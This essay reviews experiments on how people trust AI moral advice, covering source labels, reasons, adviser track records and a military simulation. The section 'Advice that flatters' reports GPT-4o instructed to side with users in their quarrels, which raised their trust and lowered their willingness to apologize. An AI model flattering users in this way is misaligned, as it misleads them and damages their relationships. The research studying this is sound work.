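People with calibrated trust follow good advice more often than bad, but the overall share of advice they follow doesn't show whether they do. Suppose an AI makes a yes-or-no recommendation in each of 100 moral cases and is right in 70. Two people each follow 70 of the recommendations. One follows all the good ones and rejects all the bad ones, so she is right every time. The other picks 70 at random. On average, she follows 49 good recommendations and rejects 9 bad ones, so she is right in 58 cases, fewer than the 70 she would get right by following every recommendation.

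Testing whether trust is calibrated requires both good and bad advice, and a standard for telling them apart. Most experiments on AI moral advice lack either the bad advice or the standard. They can still show which features of advice people respond to, such as who gave it, what reasons came with it and whether it was welcome.

### GPT-4 and a newspaper ethicist

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the same questions, and gave it one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The newspaper published all 20 dilemmas after GPT-4's release, so the model's training data probably didn't include Appiah's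 answers.

For a pilot study, the researchers recruited 100 people online, 69 business students, and 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. None of them knew who had written which answer. Some rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, with a 95 percent interval of -0.26 to 0.48. Others saw both answers and picked the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time overall, with 59.6 percent for the online participants, 55.5 percent for the experts and 51.3 percent for the business students. Only the online participants' preference was statistically reliable. Because there were so few experts, their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent.

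In the main experiment, 642 online participants each considered five of the dilemmas and imagined being the reader who had sent in each question. Their answers had no real consequences.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Receiving advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | The answer more useful to the reader | 46.8% |
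| Both answers, without their sources | The answer more useful to the reader | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people resist AI advice much less once they have seen how good it is. The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent is weak evidence for this because the question also changed. Someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still want a human to advise them. The researchers acknowledge that the new question may explain part of the rise.

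The experiment also had no group that saw poor advice from the AI, so reading any fluent answer might have made people more willing to choose it, whatever its quality. Because the researchers defined quality as how useful participants found the advice, the experiment can't show whether the answers people found useful were good.

In four dilemmas, fewer people chose the AI after reading its answer than before, which is the best hint that participants noticed differences in quality. Meincke and colleagues observe that Appiah had said clearly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. People may have marked down a vague answer, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results.

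The last two rows are easier to compare, because both groups read the same answers and were asked the same question. Showing the sources lowered the AI's share by 7 points. This could reflect aversion to AI, but participants also learned that the other answer came from a human expert, and they might reasonably have trusted an expert on points they couldn't judge themselves. Showing another group only one of the two labels would help separate these explanations.

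### Guessing that a machine wrote it

Outside an experiment, people often have to guess whether a text comes from a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked participants whether a human or an AI had written justifications for moral and everyday choices, and whether they agreed with the justifications. People guessed better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time. They agreed less with texts they thought an AI had written, whoever the real author was.

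*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the work, gives more detail. The researchers collected yes-or-no verdicts with short justifications on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, which are now very old. Another 230 people judged a selection of these responses. They earned 5 cents for each correct guess about the author, but agreeing or disagreeing with a response had no consequences.

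Participants identified the author correctly 64 percent of the time when the texts came from people or the older model, and 71 percent with the newer one. When the researchers had the older model's texts shortened and typing errors added, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Participants seem to have relied on length and typing errors, and on first-person words, which human writers used more. These features are weak evidence of whether a moral argument is sound, and they didn't reliably predict whether participants agreed with it.

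When the researchers compared the texts by who had actually written them, participants agreed more with humans on everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer, and more with the AI on the most emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people. But the agreement score combined agreement with the verdict and with the justification, so people may have preferred the AI's verdicts without finding its reasoning any better.

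The researchers didn't tell participants who had written each text, so participants had to guess. Disliking an argument may have led them to suspect a machine, rather than the suspicion leading them to reject a good argument. Someone who finds an argument cold, for example, may decide that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues themselves suggest that people might credit arguments they like to humans to avoid having agreed with a machine.

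A third factor could also explain the link. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits, using words such as "lives" and "save". Myers and Everett found that people also expect AI to reason this way. The same words could therefore have made a text seem both wrong and machine-written, even if participants had no bias against AI-written text. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random, so their 7-point difference is better evidence of how much knowing the source matters.

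### Following advice that comes without reasons

If people judge advice by its content, they should find a recommendation less persuasive when it comes without an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 people in the United States. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The case was imaginary, and their answers did not affect their pay.

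Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, when it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes recommended against it. Half of them saw only the recommendation, without the argument for it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

| Adviser | Argument included | Called pushing right after advice to sacrifice one | Called pushing right after advice against it |
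|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the adviser made a statistically significant difference. Only the direction of the advice did, and its effect was very large. If the dilemma has a right answer, about half of these people received wrong advice, and most of that half followed it. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people. Most people normally reject pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice in favour of it moved people further than the advice against it.

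Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29). They also thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser. But neither the presence of an argument nor the source of the advice affected their judgements.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas distressing, accept any advice that lets them stop thinking, and justify it afterwards. Their evidence is that, among people who followed the advice, those who got it from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who got identical advice from the moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 when it included an argument). On this account, people make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority by finding its advice more convincing. Hüholt and Szech similarly think people raise their opinion of an AI in order to delegate to it.

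The researchers dismiss the possibility that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, partly because they think this would require random assignment to have failed. But even if random assignment worked, the label itself could have changed how plausible the text seemed. In 2023, many people expected little from a chatbot, and a coherent paragraph may have impressed them more than the same paragraph from an expert. This would explain the ratings without self-justification, though it wouldn't explain why arguments failed to increase the advice's influence.

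A more basic difficulty is that the dilemma already gives the main argument for pushing the stranger, which is that five people will die otherwise. Deleting the sentences that spell this out removes little information, so someone who carefully weighed the reasons might respond the same way to both versions. Still, the bare recommendation shouldn't have moved such a person far, unless she took it as evidence that one side was stronger than she had thought.

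### Deferring or weighing the reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish two ways advice can change someone's mind. A person defers if she adopts a new view because the adviser recommended it, and weighs the reasons if she adopts it because she judges the adviser's reasons to be good. She can do both at once. Philosophers often object to moral deference even when the advice is right, because someone who defers doesn't come to understand why it is right.

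Deferring to an adviser can be consistent with calibrated trust. A person who can't assess the reasons for a piece of advice may still know that the adviser has usually been right, and give the advice more weight for that. Someone able to assess the reasons may safely ignore the adviser's record, but a person who responds to neither has no way to tell good advice from bad. Landes and colleagues tested responses to both with hypothetical everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer online who would pay $300.

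In the first of their three studies, 189 UK participants read advice written by GPT-4o but labelled as coming either from that model or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. On a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, answers differed by about 13 points depending on which option the advice supported. Participants rated the human as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to how far they followed the advice. With so few participants, the margin of error for the difference between the labels is roughly 11 points either way, so this study alone can't show that the two advisers were equally persuasive.

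The second study tested whether people take an adviser's record into account. Its 490 participants chatted with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o under another name. The researchers had instructed it to give useless advice to half of them. It told one participant, who had asked about teammates not doing their share, to try interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50.

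AdviceAI then gave everyone a sensible-looking recommendation on a dilemma they had already answered. The answers of people who read altruistic advice and people who read selfish advice moved apart by about 24 points if AdviceAI had been useful before, and by about 29 points if it had been useless. This difference could easily be due to chance. By the published estimates, a good record could plausibly have added at most about 5 points to the advice's influence.

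People's trust ratings followed the adviser's record, but their reliance on the advice did not. This needn't be irrational, because a good reason is still good when it comes from an adviser who usually gives nonsensical advice. Participants who judged the final advice on its merits could have ignored that record.

The third study tested whether they were doing that. After several useful exchanges with AdviceAI, 663 people each read one of three versions of a recommendation to take the selfish option. One version gave ordinary reasons, another gave no reasons and restated the dilemma at similar length, and the last gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price.

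The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and adding ordinary reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from that option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb, accepting a recommendation if it "seems good enough" and rejecting it if something is obviously wrong. They urge caution about the movement away from absurd advice, which they hadn't predicted.

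The evidence that people ignore good reasons is weaker than the evidence that they reject absurd ones. The published averages imply that a recommendation with ordinary reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than a recommendation without reasons. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so ordinary reasons could have added nothing or doubled the effect of the recommendation alone. The recommendation without reasons also repeated that the laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200, which is the main reason for the selfish choice. As in the trolley experiment, participants may have supplied the argument themselves.

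People could also be swayed by advice they thought less of. In the first study, participants rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and selfish advice at 39. In the second, participants again thought less of AdviceAI when it gave selfish advice, but that advice changed their answers more, by an average of 22 points compared with 15 for altruistic advice. One benign explanation is that most participants leaned towards altruism at the start, so they had more room to move towards selfishness.

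### When reasons made a difference

An experiment in Moscow suggests that reasons matter more when the advice is surprising. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people answer 18 imaginary dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In 12 of them, an adviser first gave an answer chosen to contradict what people there usually think. The adviser was either a recorded synthetic voice presented as an AI or a group of six people working for the researchers. A control group answered without advice.

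Some participants also heard the AI justify its answers in one or two sentences, for example by appealing to minimizing harm. They went along with the AI considerably more than participants who heard only its answers (d = 0.80), and about as much as others did with the group of six people. Participants who conformed to the group often did so only out loud. What they said differed from what they wrote privately in 56 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent among those who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the reasons changed people's minds, though they didn't check whether the change lasted.

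In interviews afterwards, people who had heard only answers tended to explain them as mistakes by a machine that needed more training. Those who had heard reasons more often described the AI as rational and well informed about ethics. This result could differ from the others because a bare recommendation may be enough when both options seem defensible, as with the laptop, but one that seems wrong may need reasons to keep people from dismissing it.

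If so, attending to reasons doesn't guarantee better calibration, and in this experiment it made people more likely to accept answers that most people around them would reject. Those answers are bad advice if judged by public agreement, but some might be right by another standard. The experiment had only about 40 people per group. Venerina and colleagues also describe their measure of conformity unclearly, saying that its reference answers came from the control group, who had heard no advice to conform to. The result needs repeating before we can put much confidence in it.

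*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation with four studies of sacrificial and everyday dilemmas, provides a different kind of evidence that the content of advice matters. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice, people's decisions depended on what each recommended and how helpful they found it, not on which adviser was the AI. In another study, people decided before reading any advice, and those who found the advice more helpful were more likely to change their decision. Finding the advice helpful might mean they had weighed it, but people who have just changed their minds also have a reason to call the advice helpful.

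### Three months with the same adviser

Most of these participants knew their adviser for only a few minutes, but people who work with an AI for months might learn when to ignore it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months in a realistic command-and-control simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The cadets were randomly assigned either a humanoid robot (41 cadets) or a human (21) as their assistant.

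The cadets then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving the soldiers and sacrificing the civilians, with about 4 million. They answered first alone, then after their assistant advised them in writing to minimize total deaths, and again after it advised them to minimize civilian deaths.

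After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 people changed their answer. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. The first recommendation had almost the same effect whether it came from the robot or the human (49 and 48 percent changed their answer), but the groups were so small that a true difference of 25 points in either direction would be hard to rule out.

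The assistant's second recommendation changed the priority but added no new facts. A cadet who had already weighed total deaths against civilian deaths had little reason to change their answer even once. However, the second change may reflect the cadets' own views more than deference to the assistant, since most began closer to protecting civilians and the second recommendation let them return to that position. By the end, 19 cadets protected civilians more than in their first answer and only one protected them less. Everyone received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so Tossell and colleagues can't separate the influence of the advice from second thoughts.

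Cadets with a robot adviser and those with a human one differed more in their comments than in their decisions. Several with a robot questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but none in that group doubted his basic capacity for moral reasoning.

Their three months of training made this the most realistic relationship with an adviser in any of these experiments, but the decision still wasn't real. The training had also shown them how well the assistant analysed threats, which is a different skill from weighing soldiers' lives against civilians'. A long record can improve trust only if it includes the kind of judgement that a person later relies on. Tossell and colleagues didn't report whether the assistant had given any moral advice in the simulation or, if it had, how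 accurate that advice was.

### Advice that flatters

The participants in the studies so far had no personal interest in either answer. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually hope to hear that they were right, and chatbots often tell them so. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects people who are seeking advice.

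For the first of two experiments, the researchers took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the top comment had said the writer was in the wrong, while GPT-4o had disagreed. The 804 participants imagined being the writer of one of these posts and read an AI answer that either sided with them or told them they were at fault.

In the second experiment, 800 people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable. In both experiments, participants then rated themselves and the AI.

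| Difference when the AI approved instead of disapproving | Imagined quarrel | Own past quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's abilities | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Moral trust in the AI | 6% higher | 9% higher |

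Moral trust here is the average of six ratings, such as how truthful, considerate and genuine the AI is. In the experiment with imagined quarrels, participants trusted the AI more when its advice was worse, judged by the forum's verdict. None of the other studies comes as close to showing that trust rises as advice gets worse.

The result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it looks. The other AI disapproved of the participant, so people may have penalized criticism instead of rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral AI, which could have separated the two. The ratings may also partly describe the AI's manner, because an AI that takes someone's side comes across as more considerate, and people aren't wrong to say so.

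The effect of tone supports this. The researchers wrote each answer to the imagined quarrels in two styles, one like a machine and one like a close friend. Their estimates imply that siding with the participant raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the answer sounded like a machine, but hardly at all when it sounded like a friend. A warm tone seems to have raised moral trust about as much as agreement did, even when the AI told people they were wrong. This is encouraging for developers who want people to listen to an honest adviser, but it also means that moral trust can rise without any change in the substance of the advice.

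Nobody knows who was right in the participants' own quarrels, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Both versions of the AI had their verdict before the conversation started, one approving of everyone and the other condemning everyone, so neither deserved much trust as a judge. Participants couldn't easily have found this out from a single conversation. They mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the flattering AI as when describing the critical one, and some called the flattery an honest assessment.

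A person would be more likely to notice that an AI agrees with whoever is asking if she described the same quarrel to it twice, once from her own side and once from the other person's. If it agreed with both, its approval would mean little. But someone who enjoys the approval has little reason to try this.

Having a personal stake in the answer may also have changed what participants counted as good advice. Landes and colleagues' participants rated altruistic advice much higher than selfish advice, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an AI that told them they had nothing to apologize for. Advice to make a sacrifice is easier to admire when the sacrifice is imaginary, as it was in Landes and colleagues' scenario about a stranger's laptop. But the experiments differ in too many ways to prove that personal stake explains the difference, and Cheng and colleagues' participants also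 preferred approval when the quarrel was imagined.

### When the consequences are one's own

Cheng and colleagues came closest to studying people with something to lose, because a person who decides not to apologize may damage a real relationship. But the quarrels were past and fairly minor, and the researchers recorded only what participants said they were willing to do. At the end, they also told everyone that they had assigned the AI's opinion in advance, which gave participants a reason to disregard it.

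In the other experiments, changing an answer had no consequences for anyone. People had little reason to read an argument closely, and someone who moved a slider by 10 points may only have thought the advice seemed sensible. Real consequences could make people more careful, so they may accept poor advice less readily than these studies suggest.

Real consequences could also make people less careful. Krügel and colleagues think people follow advice to escape the burden of a dilemma. If that is right, people should follow advice more readily when the dilemma is real, because they don't have to live with the results of a hypothetical choice. Hüholt and Szech's explanation supports the same prediction, because someone who wants relief from a decision has a reason not to look for faults in the advice.

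An experiment that varied both the stakes and the quality of the advice would show whether real stakes mainly make people more careful or mainly make them want relief. Researchers could give each participant either a sound or a flawed AI recommendation about a donation. The flawed one might misstate how many children a charity would reach. They could also vary the probability that the decision is carried out, as Chen and Schonger did. If real stakes make people more careful, the difference between how often they follow sound and flawed advice should grow. If people want relief, they should follow both more often, and the difference should stay the same or shrink.
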